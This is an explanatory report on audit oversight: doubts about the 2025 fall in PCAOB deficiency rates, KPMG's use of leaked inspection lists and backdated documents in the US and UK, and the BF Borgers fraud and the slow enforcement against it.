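Inspectors have to decide how much evidence is enough, and some of these decisions are close. In one of EY's three deficient audits from 2025, EY tested a company's review of the money it owed customers under sales incentives, but did not evaluate how the reviewers judged whether the underlying budgets were reasonable. Another inspector might have accepted that. In a second audit, a technology company recorded no tax on some foreign earnings because it said it would keep them invested abroad, and EY did little to check those plans beyond asking management. It seems less likely that an inspector would accept this.

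If inspectors had only become more lenient about close calls, they should still have reported the plainer failures. Deficiencies in how EY tested its clients' internal controls, where many of the close calls arise, fell from 13 audits in 2024 to 2. But plainer failures, where EY did too little testing of an important account or a known risk, also fell, from 6 to 1. At KPMG, these stayed at 4. The EY figures give some support to the view that its work improved, though the same inspectors decided what went into both categories.

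A correction by the company is better evidence, since the inspectors cannot make one themselves. Clients of EY, KPMG and PwC corrected their accounts or their reports on internal control in four cases connected with the 2023 inspections, four connected with the 2024 inspections and none connected with the 2025 inspections. One PwC client in the 2025 sample did restate its accounts, but for reasons unrelated to the inspection. The fall in corrections fits either explanation, because a company is unlikely to correct an error if nobody raises it.

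The earlier rise in deficiency rates is as open to doubt as the fall. The Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. EY's rate rose from 21% in 2021 to 46% in 2022, by the firm's own figures in EY (2025). Anyone who doubts that audits improved enough in a year to cut the rate by 23 points should probably also doubt that they worsened enough to raise it by 25. The high rates coincided with Williams's time as chair, and inspectors may have been stricter then than before or since. The PCAOB's leaders treated those high rates as evidence that audits were getting worse, so they have little ground to object when firms treat low rates as evidence that audits are getting better.

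### Pressure on the regulator

The PCAOB was in a weak position while inspectors worked on the 2025 reports. The House passed a bill that would have abolished it, and it survived only because the Senate removed the provision. According to Kramer, the SEC then replaced all but one of its board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. Williams was forced out in July 2025. Botic, a former head of inspections, led the board until Logothetis took office on February 10, 2026. In August 2026 the PCAOB also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

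In 2025 the board completed 28 enforcement cases over the conduct of audits before Williams left and only five under Botic, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). More than 98% of that year's penalties in such cases came under Williams. She may have hurried to finish cases before leaving, and inspectors do not decide which cases the board brings. Still, the contrast makes it more plausible that a change in leadership could affect inspections.

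Kramer thinks it did. He argues that improvement should have slowed as the rate approached zero, but it accelerated. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the 2025 rate would have been 17%, or about 44 deficient audits. Leaving out the 2022 figure gives 14%, or about 36. The actual number was 20. When the PCAOB published the previous year's results, it issued a press release about the improvement and a staff study analysing it. In August 2026 it only listed the new reports. The October staff update partly addresses this complaint, but it came two months later and did not settle what caused the improvement.

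His most original evidence is the dates on the reports. The previous year's four reports were all dated February 26, 2025, and the PCAOB published them on March 31. This time, Deloitte's and KPMG's reports are dated May 21, 2026, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22, and the PCAOB published all four on August 13.

Kramer doubts that the delay to EY's report came from new board members needing time to learn the process, since they approved two other reports in May but took another two months to approve EY's. He also thinks it unlikely that staff would need so long for a few technical questions. The remaining possibilities are that firms persuaded the board to remove findings from the drafts or persuaded the SEC to overturn them. He thinks the first is more likely because redacted versions of the reports would normally appear during an SEC review, and none did.

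SEC reviews do sometimes change reports. In 2026 the PCAOB updated an earlier inspection report "based on an SEC determination".

Kramer also points out that Logothetis, Logothetis's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY. The chief accountant can rule on firms' requests for review. EY had the largest improvement and the latest report. If EY challenged its findings, the public should know whether these officials stayed out of the decision, but neither the PCAOB nor the SEC has said.

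Kramer writes that to conclude officials whitewashed the reports "requires piling one speculation on top of another", but he thinks it even more speculative to assume that all four firms transformed their audits at once. He suggests that clients' audit committees ask the firms for their draft reports and any findings that later disappeared. Congress could demand the same material, and he argues that the secrecy rules would probably not prevent it.

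The reports' completion dates are weaker evidence of intervention than they first appear. Deloitte ended with the same low deficiency rate as EY, but its report was among the first to be finished. PwC's report came later, although its rate fell only modestly. Kramer allows that Deloitte and KPMG may have raised challenges that the board found easier to settle, but if early and late reports can both indicate intervention, we can infer little from the dates.

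EY's forecast is a bigger problem for the theory. In December 2025, before Logothetis joined the board, EY wrote in *A message from our leadership* that it expected its rate to "fall below 10%". With 64 audits inspected, that means at most six deficient audits, down from 18. The number eventually fell by 15, and EY had forecast at least 12 of that drop months before the dates that Kramer finds suspicious. EY could have been counting on winning disputes under friendlier leadership, but it would have needed to be very confident to announce the result in advance. Botic's early figures, from September 2025, also showed fewer deficiencies.

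So if pressure lowered the rates, most of its effect probably came earlier, while inspectors were deciding what to write up. Inspectors who had watched Congress nearly abolish their employer might have written up fewer borderline cases without being told to. There is no direct evidence that they did, and the published reports could not show it. The most likely explanation seems to be a mixture of real improvement continuing from 2023 and some extra leniency in 2025, but the available evidence does not show how much of the fall each explains.

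### The SEC's examination

The SEC has the authority to look further, although Kramer suspects it of applying the pressure. It began examining the PCAOB's inspection programme in September 2025. SEC officials told GAO that they gave the examination priority because inspections are central to the PCAOB's work, so much time had passed since 2009, and the industry had complained of inconsistent results. The examiners are assessing whether the PCAOB's procedures and organisation lead inspectors to apply the same approach everywhere.

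GAO thinks the SEC had reason to act sooner. From 2022 to 2024 the PCAOB's leaders warned that deficiency rates were high or rising and that audit quality was declining, and GAO argues that this conclusion deserved closer examination. Academic research had also raised questions about the effects of inspections. The SEC did examine the PCAOB's governance in 2022 and its inspections of brokers' auditors in 2023. In January 2026 it moved responsibility for examining the PCAOB to a unit with more staff and more relevant experience.

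The examination was still under way in March 2026, the latest status in GAO's September report, and the SEC has not announced an outcome. An examination of consistency could help settle the dispute if it compared inspectors' draft findings with the published ones in both years. A better test would give one team of inspectors a mixed set of audit files from 2024 and 2025, without the original findings, and have them judge all the files by the same standard. If the team found about as many deficiencies in the 2025 files as in the 2024 ones, the fall in deficiency rates would be due more to changes in inspection than to better audits.

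## How KPMG staff obtained inspection lists and misled inspectors

That test would require rereading old audit files, which only works if the files accurately record what the auditors did. In the United States, KPMG staff obtained confidential PCAOB lists of audits due for inspection and reworked some of the files before inspectors arrived. KPMG staff in the United Kingdom created documents during inspections and presented them as part of the original audits.

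### The leaked PCAOB lists

The fullest account of the American case is the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order whose facts KPMG admitted. In 2013 PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits they reviewed (46%), up from 34% the year before, and the SEC's accounting staff were highly critical. In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, an associate director at the PCAOB who had worked on its inspections of the firm. He became a partner in KPMG's national office, reporting to Thomas Whittle, who handled PCAOB inspections. Whittle reported to David Middendorf, who ran the office's work on audit quality.

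Before leaving the PCAOB, Sweet copied confidential files onto a personal hard drive. They included the list of KPMG audits the board planned to inspect in 2015, the areas inspectors would focus on, and the criteria for choosing audits. On Sweet's first day at KPMG, May 4, 2015, Middendorf asked him over lunch whether the PCAOB would inspect a particular bank. Sweet later testified that he indicated it would, and that Middendorf told him the next day to "remember where [your] paycheck came from". Within about a week, Whittle had the list and forwarded it to Middendorf, adding, "Obviously, very sensitive. We will not be broadcasting this."

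By then KPMG had locked all but two of the files on the list, and the SEC found no sign that anyone changed them. But KPMG could still use the list to coach partners, and Whittle had Sweet explain to some of them why the PCAOB had chosen their audits, so that they could tailor their answers to the inspectors' concerns.

KPMG got the next list earlier. Cynthia Holder, another PCAOB inspector and a friend of Sweet's, had joined the firm in August 2015. Her friend Jeffrey Wada still worked at the PCAOB and was angry at missing a promotion. On March 28, 2016, he phoned Holder and read her the names of 13 KPMG clients whose audits the board planned to inspect. Sweet passed the names to Middendorf, Whittle and David Britt, who co-led the firm's banking group. KPMG had already signed its opinions on these companies, but auditors then had 45 days to assemble the final file, and the files were still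 open.

Seven of the 13 were banks in a programme that KPMG had set up to improve its auditing of loan-loss allowances. Over the next few weeks, national office staff reviewed these seven files and suggested changes, and the audit teams decided which to make. Britt hid the purpose of the reviews by telling partners that they were routine work on all 35 audits in the programme. The SEC did not describe individual changes, so it is unclear how many recorded work the auditors had done and how many hid the fact that work was missing.

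The inspection results improved sharply. Inspectors had no comments that year on KPMG's auditing of general loan-loss allowances, an area they had often criticised. They also marked two of the banks' audits as "positive quality events", meaning that the PCAOB wanted to learn what had made them so good. After the leak was discovered, the PCAOB inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in the auditing of loan-loss allowances in six.

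If the seven reworked files and the ten replacements had been equally likely to be deficient, the chance that all six deficient files would be replacements would have been about 1 in 59. This suggests that a few weeks of editing made a large difference to the results, but the comparison is imperfect. Inspectors may have been stricter with the replacements because they had just been deceived, and some of the six deficiencies may have concerned other parts of the allowance.

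In February 2017 Wada supplied an inspection list of 47 audits. KPMG had not finished these audits, so it could still change the work itself as well as the audit files. When Sweet asked what to do with the list, Middendorf replied that it was "too good not to use". Sweet warned several partners of the coming inspections, and one of them suspected a leak. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, and the firm reported the matter to the PCAOB before anyone had changed the relevant files.

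Scott Marcello, then head of KPMG's audit practice, had learned of an earlier leak and done nothing, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. In 2017 he told the firm's lawyers about another leak only after colleagues said they would if he didn't. The PCAOB (2022) fined him $100,000 for failing to supervise his staff, which was then its largest penalty on an individual in a settled case.

KPMG itself paid $50 million and had to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls, as the SEC announced in *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The penalty also covered cheating on internal training exams. Auditors at every level shared answers, and some edited a web link to lower the pass mark, sometimes passing with less than 25% of their answers correct.

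### Why the criminal convictions fell

In March 2019 a jury in New York convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud and conspiracy to commit wire fraud. The court sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, according to Latham & Watkins' *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec*. Britt, Sweet, Whittle and Holder pleaded guilty.

All six convictions have since been thrown out, after a ruling in an unrelated case. The wire fraud charges required prosecutors to show that the inspection lists were "property". In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Blaszczak* that advance knowledge of what an agency planned to regulate was not government property. That case involved leaks from the agency that runs Medicare, as the law firm Patterson Belknap explains in *Second Circuit Opines on Scope of Supreme Court's Kelly Precedent*. Prosecutors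 then conceded that their evidence had not shown the PCAOB's lists to be property either. In December 2023 the appeals court sent the KPMG case back to the trial court for dismissal, according to King & Spalding.

In early 2024 the trial court vacated the convictions and guilty pleas. The judge also threw out Holder's conviction for conspiring to defraud the SEC, even though the *Blaszczak* ruling did not affect that charge, as Bloomberg Law reported in *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*.

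KPMG's admissions and its $50 million penalty still stand. The SEC had also barred Britt and Whittle indefinitely from practising as accountants before it, according to a summary in Compliance Week's *All KPMG cheating scandal articles*. But it is now much harder to use federal fraud law to deter inspectors from leaking lists.

### The false documents about Carillion and Regenersis

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates auditors in the United Kingdom and inspects individual audits, much as the PCAOB does. In 2015 it inspected KPMG's audit of Regenersis, an electronics repair company, for the year to June 2014. In October 2017 it inspected KPMG's 2016 audit of Carillion, a construction company that became insolvent in January 2018.

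KPMG staff misled the inspectors with three sets of documents, which the FRC describes in *Sanctions against KPMG and others in connection with Regenersis & Carillion audits* (2022):

- At Regenersis, the inspectors received a working paper on goodwill, the part of the price of an acquired business that exceeds the value of its identifiable assets. Staff misled them about when and how it had been made, and it described audit work that the team had not done.
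- At Carillion, staff produced minutes of "clearance" meetings, in which the main audit team went over results with the auditors of Carillion's overseas operations. They wrote the minutes during the inspection, months after the audit, and presented them as originals.
- Staff also created a spreadsheet during the Carillion inspection to show how the team had chosen construction contracts for testing. It too described work that the team had not done.

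An independent tribunal heard the case over five weeks in January and February 2022. Stuart Smith, who led the Regenersis audit, had settled shortly beforehand. The FRC had accused him of misleading inspectors about KPMG partner Peter Meehan's role in the audit, according to *The Executive Counsel to the FRC v KPMG* by QEB Hollis Whiteman, the barristers' chambers that represented the FRC. The exclusions in the table are from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales.

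| Person and role | Outcome | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Meehan, partner on Carillion | Dishonest over the minutes; lacked integrity over the spreadsheet | £250,000 fine, excluded for 10 years |
| Alistair Wright, senior manager on both | Dishonest over the goodwill paper and the minutes | £45,000 fine, excluded for 8 years |
| Adam Bennett, manager on Regenersis, senior manager on Carillion | Dishonest over the goodwill paper and the minutes; lacked integrity over the spreadsheet | £40,000 fine, excluded for 8 years |
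| Richard Kitchen, senior manager on Carillion | Dishonest over the minutes and the spreadsheet | £30,000 fine, excluded for 7 years |
| Stuart Smith, director who led Regenersis | Admitted recklessly misleading inspectors | £150,000 fine, excluded for 3 years |
| Pratik Paw, assistant manager on Carillion | Lacked integrity over the minutes, but was not dishonest | Severe reprimand |

The tribunal fined KPMG £20 million but reduced the fine to £14.4 million because the firm had reported itself, cooperated and admitted responsibility. KPMG also received a severe reprimand, agreed to pay £3.95 million towards the cost of the investigation, and had to appoint an independent reviewer to examine how it dealt with inspectors.

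The tribunal found the FRC's separate charge about the content of the minutes not proved, so the deception it established concerned when and why staff had written them. Even an accurate account of a real meeting misleads inspectors if someone writes it months later to fill a gap in the file. The FRC did not allege in this case that KPMG had audited either company badly. It was investigating the Carillion audit separately.

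The FRC opened its investigation in November 2018 after KPMG reported the Carillion matter. The FRC added Regenersis in July 2019 after a further report from the firm, according to the FRC (2021). The tribunal concluded that the misconduct came to light only because KPMG reported it, according to *The FRC Disciplinary Tribunal's Decision in KPMG* (2023) by the lawyers Richard Highley, Julian Bubb Humfryes and Victoria Grantham. By that account, the FRC's inspectors had missed the deception over Regenersis for about four years.

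### Why improving the file pays

Inspectors judge a finished audit mostly from its file, so a firm can get a better inspection result by auditing better or by improving the file. After the firm signs the audit opinion, it can only improve the file.

This also makes an inspection less informative about the firm's other audits. Suppose 20% of the audits at Hale, the imaginary firm with 1,000 audits a year, are deficient. Inspectors who picked 55 typical audits would expect to find 11 with deficiencies. If Hale learns which 55 they picked and repairs nine of the 11 deficient files, the inspectors will find only two, a rate below 4%. But 189 of the 945 uninspected audits, or 20%, are still deficient. The result would be just as misleading if Hale used the list to do honest extra work on those nine audits before signing, as KPMG could have done with the 2017 list.

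KPMG's training exams had a similar weakness. Auditors who lowered the pass mark were certified as having learned the material, whether or not they had. The PCAOB has accepted mandatory training with a test as part of some firms' remedies for quality control problems. A regulator that looks only at pass rates could not detect this cheating.

The tribunal accepted that none of the British staff stood to benefit financially, according to Osborne Clarke's *FRC obtains significant sanctions against audit team members* (2022). They seem to have acted to avoid a bad inspection.

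### Where preparation becomes deception

Firms routinely prepare for inspections, and most of this preparation is lawful. One example is the "army of people" that Logothetis remembered firms sending to review workpapers. Ho reports that Logothetis presented this as part of how firms assess their own risks and did not suggest that it was improper.

In April 2015, KPMG hired a consultant to predict which of its audits the PCAOB would inspect the next year. A firm can reasonably make such predictions from public information and its own experience. KPMG's predictions became improper when, by Sweet's account, Middendorf and Whittle told him to give the consultant everything he knew about how the PCAOB chose audits, including the confidential material.

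It also depends on whether the file accurately records what the auditors did and when. If reviewers find before the opinion that a test is missing, they can have the team perform it, which improves the audit. After the opinion, the team can still put its existing papers in order, but it can't present new work as old. The FRC says in its *Annual Enforcement Review 2023* (2023) that people under investigation should rarely create material after the event. If they have a good reason to, such as typing up handwritten notes, they should disclose when and why they did it and hand over the original. If the team had labelled the Carillion minutes honestly, they would probably have led only to criticism of KPMG's record-keeping.

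Coaching is harder to judge. KPMG's training materials told staff to give inspectors the "best first answer", because the national office believed that answers strongly affected whether inspectors found a deficiency. Helping a nervous auditor explain a sound test clearly is fine, but coaching can also help a fluent auditor defend a weak test, and an inspector may not be able to tell the difference.

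Even lawful preparation can misdirect effort if it focuses on the audits inspectors are likely to choose instead of those that pose the most risk to investors. The two groups overlap because inspectors choose most audits by risk, so a large team of reviewers may well go where it is needed, though it would do more good before the firm signs the audit report.

### What would have caught them

**Unannounced selection** would have stopped most of the American scheme. If the PCAOB had chosen audits only after firms had locked their files, Wada would have had no list to read out in March 2016 while the files were open, or to send in February 2017 while the audits were under way. The board's inspection of the ten replacement banks came close to this, since KPMG had locked those files long before anyone knew inspectors would want them. The drawback is that inspectors would have to start later, and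 their reports are already slow.

The firm could still have used Sweet's information to guess which audits the board would choose. Random selection limits the value of such guesses. So does reviewing unexpected parts of an audit, which the PCAOB said in its report on KPMG's 2019 inspection that it might do. Neither would have helped in Britain, because the staff created their documents after the inspectors had chosen the audits and begun asking questions.

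The American case is unusually direct evidence for locking audit files early. In 2015 KPMG had the inspection list but had already locked nearly all the files, and apparently nobody changed them. In 2016 it had a list while files were still open, and staff reworked seven of them. KPMG now locks its electronic files within two business days of issuing an opinion. The PCAOB's newer 14-day limit would have protected any file in the 2016 case whose opinion KPMG had signed by March 14.

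Locking the audit file would not by itself have stopped the British staff, who claimed that their documents belonged to the original audit and someone had left them off the file by mistake. The excuse was plausible because auditors do make such mistakes. In 4 of the 52 KPMG audits that PCAOB inspectors reviewed in 2018, the firm had not assembled a complete file within 45 days, according to the accounting news site Going Concern. Inspectors could require a firm to prove when it made a late document before they accept it, which would be fairer than refusing all late documents.

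Locking a file also preserves anything false that staff put in it before the deadline. According to the FRC's review, PwC staff auditing a dockyard owned by the engineering company Babcock filled in a working paper in advance, which created a false record of the evidence they had obtained.

**Metadata checks** would have worked better in Britain, though checking only a file's creation date could have failed. Paw's instructions were to copy the minutes into an old document, according to City AM's *Junior KPMG auditor 'should have questioned' manager's instructions, tribunal says*, so the date might have looked right. A full edit history would probably have shown the new text appearing during the inspection. Emails can settle the matter, and the tribunal described KPMG's as fundamental to its decisions. The FRC's investigators often request emails and text messages. Its inspectors could do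 the same for a few randomly chosen audits, so that staff would have to worry about it in every inspection.

In the American case, an edit history would have shown a burst of changes to seven banks' files after KPMG signed its opinions. The rules allowed auditors to tidy their files during that period, so the changes alone would not have proved anything, but they would have given inspectors a reason to ask what prompted them.

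**Interviews** are useful only if inspectors choose the right people. Much of the deception in Britain was in what staff told inspectors, so talking further with the same managers would have added little. Inspectors could have asked the overseas auditors whether anyone had sent them minutes at the time. They could also have spoken alone to Paw, who was 25 and not yet qualified, and who might have admitted what he had been told to do. In the United States, audit partners could not have revealed much, because Middendorf and Whittle had forbidden anyone to tell them about the leaked list.

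Limits on moving between regulator and firm would have helped, but they wouldn't have applied to Wada, who never moved. Sweet went from the PCAOB to KPMG within weeks. A one-year wait would have made his 2015 list worthless, though the selection criteria might have stayed useful for longer. Holder sent Sweet a confidential document in May 2015 while he was urging KPMG to hire her. The PCAOB could require inspectors to disclose job talks with a firm and cut off their access to information about it. A long ban could discourage people with the auditing experience that good inspectors need, because they may not take the job if they can't go back to a firm. These cases can't show how often inspectors who join firms leak confidential information.

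Wada's leak of the 2016 list is the best argument for restricting access to information inside the PCAOB. He was assigned to inspect a different firm at the time and had no obvious need to know which KPMG clients were on the list. Tighter access controls might have stopped him, and an alert on large downloads might have caught Sweet copying files.

Reporting from inside KPMG exposed both schemes. The firm saved £5.6 million of its British fine partly by reporting itself, and the SEC also took its self-reporting into account. Rewarding self-reporting makes sense for a regulator that would otherwise have found nothing, but it depends on someone speaking up first. Nobody used KPMG's ethics hotline to report the exam cheating before the firm began investigating it. In the British case, Paw had volunteered to help with the Carillion inspection. Osborne Clarke, which represented one of the people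 in that case, suggests that punishing a junior like Paw could encourage others to challenge their managers, or could make them less willing to volunteer for difficult work.

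## BF Borgers: repeated inspection findings and late enforcement

KPMG's staff misled inspectors to avoid bad results, but BF Borgers, a small audit firm in Lakewood, Colorado, kept growing despite years of bad results. In four inspections of the firm between 2017 and 2022, the PCAOB found Part I.A deficiencies in 36 of the 37 audits it reviewed. In 2023 the firm ranked eighth in the country by number of publicly traded clients, according to Fortune (2024), and it audited Donald Trump's social media company. On May 3, 2024, the SEC permanently barred it from public company work.

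### What the SEC found

The SEC's order covers January 2021 to June 2023. According to the SEC (2024), 369 clients used the firm's audits or quarterly reviews in their public filings during that time, and in at least 75% of the filings the work did not meet PCAOB standards. There were at least 1,625 of these filings. Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers* reports that they included 336 annual reports, 1,039 quarterly reports and 180 registration statements (the documents a company files before selling securities to the public).

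Staff, on Benjamin Borgers's instructions, took a client's workpapers from an earlier audit, changed the dates and passed them off as the current file. The copied papers recorded planning meetings that never took place. At these meetings, the audit team is supposed to discuss the client's business and where its accounts might be wrong. The papers also showed approvals by Borgers and by a second, independent reviewer, whose approval a firm needs before it can issue an opinion. But one employee signed for the staff auditor, the partner and the reviewer within seconds, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *SEC Charges Now Suspended Audit Firm BF Borgers with Massive Fraud* (2024).

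This is a nearly pure case of box-checking, since the firm produced only the paperwork. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, and both accepted permanent bans from practising before the SEC, without admitting or denying the findings. Their clients needed new auditors for any later filings, and Debevoise & Plimpton thought those clients were unlikely to be able to file their next quarterly reports on time.

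### What inspectors had already reported

The PCAOB found deficiencies in all seven audits it reviewed in 2017, when BF Borgers had about 72 clients. The table shows the later inspections, with figures for 2019 and 2021 from the PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022) and for 2022 from Hamilton & Associates Law Group. The last column adds the 12 months during which quality control criticisms stay secret.

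| Inspection | Clients | Audits with Part I.A deficiencies | Date of report | Earliest publication of quality control criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 80 | 8 of 9 | August 16, 2021 | August 2022 |
| 2021 | 168 | 10 of 10 | December 22, 2022 | December 2023 |
| 2022 | About 170 | 11 of 11 | November 7, 2023 | November 2024 |

Across all firms the PCAOB inspected, the deficiency rate was 29% in 2020 and 34% in 2021, according to the consulting firm Protiviti (2023). Small firms usually do worse, so a fairer comparison for BF Borgers is with small American firms, whose rate was 53% in 2024. At that rate, the chance that all ten of its inspected audits would be deficient was about 1 in 570. Inspectors chose the ten for their risk, which makes the odds less extreme, but BF Borgers was still plainly worse than an ordinary small firm.

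Much of the firm's growth came before the PCAOB finished its report on the 2019 inspection. Hamilton & Associates Law Group estimates that the firm audited 95 to 100 companies in 2019, 135 in 2020 and 160 in 2021. The total then rose only slightly, to 173 in January 2024, though this net figure does not show any new clients who replaced departing ones.

The firm added a fourth audit partner to handle the extra work. One of the four was responsible for 147 audits in a year. With about 250 working days, that partner had less than two days for each audit, before counting the quarterly reviews.

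### Whether inspectors missed the fraud

Inspectors came close to the SEC's main findings. They noticed that the firm's second reviewers all signed with one shared account, under the initials "DA", and that other staff, including the partners running the audits, could use it. Two people did this second review on about 96% of the firm's audits, and inspectors thought neither was competent to do it. In one audit, staff carried out many procedures after the firm had issued its opinion.

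However, the published report does not mention copied workpapers. Inspectors described tests that the firm had failed to perform, as they would for a careless auditor. They mostly reviewed audits of 2020 accounts, and the firm would have signed many of those opinions in early 2021, after the period covered by the SEC's order had begun. If any of the ten files were copies, comparing them with the previous year's files should have shown it, but an inspector who reads only one year's file can easily mistake a copied workpaper for a poorly prepared one.

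So inspectors may well have missed the fabrication. But even without proof of fraud, they had seen by the end of the 2019 inspection at the latest that investors could not rely on the firm's opinions.

### What clients and investors could know

The criticism of partners' workloads was probably the most useful part of the 2021 report for outsiders, but the PCAOB could not publish it before December 22, 2023, almost six months after the end of the period covered by the SEC's order. It could not have published similar criticisms from the 2022 inspection until six months after the SEC had closed the firm's public practice.

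Any audit committee could have read the public part of BF Borgers's 2021 inspection report, which showed deficient evidence in all ten audits inspected. Debevoise & Plimpton correctly observe that the SEC's order, by contrast, describes no red flags that clients could have seen, since the evidence was in BF Borgers's internal papers.

More than a year after the date of that report, the firm still had 173 clients. Chris Vanover, a former PCAOB official, writes in Bloomberg Law's *BF Borgers Collapse Reveals Uncomfortable Truth About Accounting* (2024) that smaller companies chose the firm for its low fees. A company that wants a cheap signature has little reason to leave when a regulator thinks the firm's audits are poor. Publishing the quality control criticisms earlier would have helped some investors, but it probably would not have driven away all the firm's clients.

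### From a finding to a proven violation

An inspection finding carries no penalty, and the PCAOB reaches it without a hearing. To punish a firm that will not settle, the PCAOB has to bring specific charges, and its enforcement staff must show a hearing officer that the charges are more likely true than not. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act allows the heaviest sanctions, such as cancelling a firm's registration, only for intentional, knowing or reckless conduct, or repeated negligence.

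Cases take time to prove because investigators must establish who did what in each audit, usually from documents and sworn testimony. According to Hamilton & Associates Law Group, BF Borgers made this harder by deleting emails automatically. The Act keeps the PCAOB's hearings private unless the board finds good cause to open them and the parties consent. If a firm loses and asks the SEC for a review, the sanction does not take effect during the review unless the SEC decides otherwise. A firm that fights the charges can therefore keep signing audit opinions for years without its clients knowing about the case.

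There are good reasons for some of this delay. A ban usually puts an audit firm out of business, and a later win on appeal does not bring it back. Arthur Andersen, for example, did not recover after the Supreme Court overturned its conviction. Inspectors can also be wrong about how much evidence was enough, and a firm should not lose its business over one debatable judgement.

Those reasons apply only weakly to BF Borgers. The PCAOB did not have to prove intent to deceive, because repeated negligence would have been enough. The 2021 report lists 11 areas with criticisms similar to those from 2019, including the testing of revenue, fraud procedures and the second review. The PCAOB would still have had to prove negligence in each audit, but the firm's own files showed the gaps. In several audits, the team had done nothing to test an important balance.

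### What the PCAOB did

No public record shows that the PCAOB's inspectors referred BF Borgers to the board's own enforcement staff or to the SEC. In its announcement, the SEC credited "the painstaking work of the SEC staff" and named people from its Chicago office but did not mention the PCAOB. Regulators often keep referrals confidential, so there may still have been one. Much of the blame for the delay belongs to the SEC if the PCAOB told it in 2021, but most belongs to the PCAOB if it waited until 2023 or never told the SEC.

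The PCAOB did act against individual auditors. In October 2019 it suspended Brady Jensen for a year over audits from 2014 to 2016. In May 2022 it barred Bo-Shiang Lien over audits from 2015 to 2018, for at least two years according to Compliance Week's *All BF Borgers articles*. The board also fined another former partner $15,000 over audits of a software company's 2021 and 2022 accounts, as reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *Ex-BF Borgers Partner's Bad Auditing Judgment Results in $15,000 Fine*. Hamilton & Associates Law Group's account of BF Borgers' disciplinary record contains no PCAOB case against the firm or Borgers himself.

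Yet the PCAOB could discipline a firm for overloading its partners, and did so with Marcum in 2023. One Marcum partner had 75 listed clients, according to Vanover. The busiest partner at BF Borgers had about twice as many.

Canada's regulator, the Canadian Public Accountability Board (CPAB), acted faster. It inspected two of the firm's audits in 2023 and found 19 significant faults. On November 28, 2023, it banned the firm from taking new Canadian clients, ordered it to accept an independent monitor and an outside reviewer, and told it to inform its clients' audit committees. The firm took on a new client anyway and completed two audits without the reviewer. CPAB ended the firm's right to audit Canadian companies on April 8, 2024, according to CPAB's *Canadian Public Accountability Board and BF Borgers CPA PC* (2024).

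CPAB had an easier job because the firm had fewer than 50 Canadian clients and did not ask for a review of the final sanction. Still, CPAB restricted the firm within months of looking at two files, while the PCAOB had looked at 37. The difference is partly legal. CPAB imposed its restrictions in response to the inspection, whereas the PCAOB can limit a firm's business only through a disciplinary case or a settlement.

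### How often deficiencies lead to penalties

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an independent watchdog group, made a similar complaint about the largest firms in a September 2019 investigation. It counted 808 Big Four audits that inspectors had found seriously deficient since the PCAOB began work. Over the same period, the board had brought 18 cases against the four firms or their staff and fined them $6.5 million in total, or about $8,000 per deficient audit. POGO (2019) then sent a letter urging the PCAOB to improve its inspection reports.

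POGO's ratio is striking but hard to interpret, because it doesn't show how many of the 808 deserved a penalty. Many Big Four deficiencies are a single test that did not go far enough, and the PCAOB would be wrong to prosecute all of them. BF Borgers is better evidence of a gap between inspection and enforcement, because nearly every audit failed and the same faults kept recurring.

Inspection findings still far outnumber enforcement cases. In 2025 inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in about 180 of the 780 audits they reviewed, and by Cornerstone Research's count the PCAOB completed 33 cases over the conduct of audits. The two figures mostly concern different audits, because cases usually finish years after the audits they concern.

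Responsibility for these cases may also be shifting towards the SEC. In March 2026 the SEC advertised for managers to run a new group on auditor misconduct, which led to speculation about the future of the PCAOB's enforcement division, according to Foley & Lardner's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026). In August it set up a unit for accounting fraud and auditor misconduct (*SEC Establishes Financial Reporting & Accounting Unit*, 2026).

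The PCAOB then reorganised its own enforcement division in November 2026, as described by Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB targets audit risks with five new specialist enforcement units*. It now has these units:

- **Strategic risk:** audit failures linked to signs of fraud or material accounting problems
- **Superintelligence:** risks from the use of advanced AI in audits, and support for using it properly
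- **Global network firm:** cases involving the largest firms, and other complex matters
- **Non-affiliated firm:** smaller firms registered with the PCAOB
- **International:** firms outside the United States

A firm like BF Borgers would presumably go to the unit for smaller firms, or to strategic risk if someone had noticed the copying. Staff who specialise in small firms might recognise a record like this sooner. But the new structure does not change what they must prove, and they can only investigate firms that come to their attention.

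A fixed trigger for referral would address this more directly. For example, inspectors could be required to refer any firm with deficiencies in more than 80% of its inspected audits in two consecutive inspections. BF Borgers would have met that test after 2019, with deficiencies in seven of seven audits and then eight of nine. The rule would need a minimum number of audits, because a sound firm with only two inspected audits could have deficiencies in both by chance.

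The main failure over BF Borgers was that the regulator did not act sooner. It already had enough evidence to open a case, although better detection might have exposed the fraud. Earlier disclosure would have warned investors, but clients stayed with the firm even after its worst results were public. The 1,625 filings counted by the SEC average about 54 a month, so if a regulator had stopped the firm when the PCAOB issued its December 2022 report, roughly 325 of them would have needed a different auditor. That estimate excludes everything the firm signed between July 2023 and the following May.

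## What studies find when inspections begin

BF Borgers did badly in four inspections in a row without improving, but we can't tell from one firm what inspections do to auditors in general. Firms that do improve may be reacting to the inspectors, or to new laws, lawsuits or nervous clients. To separate these causes, researchers look for cases where the PCAOB inspected some audit firms earlier than others.

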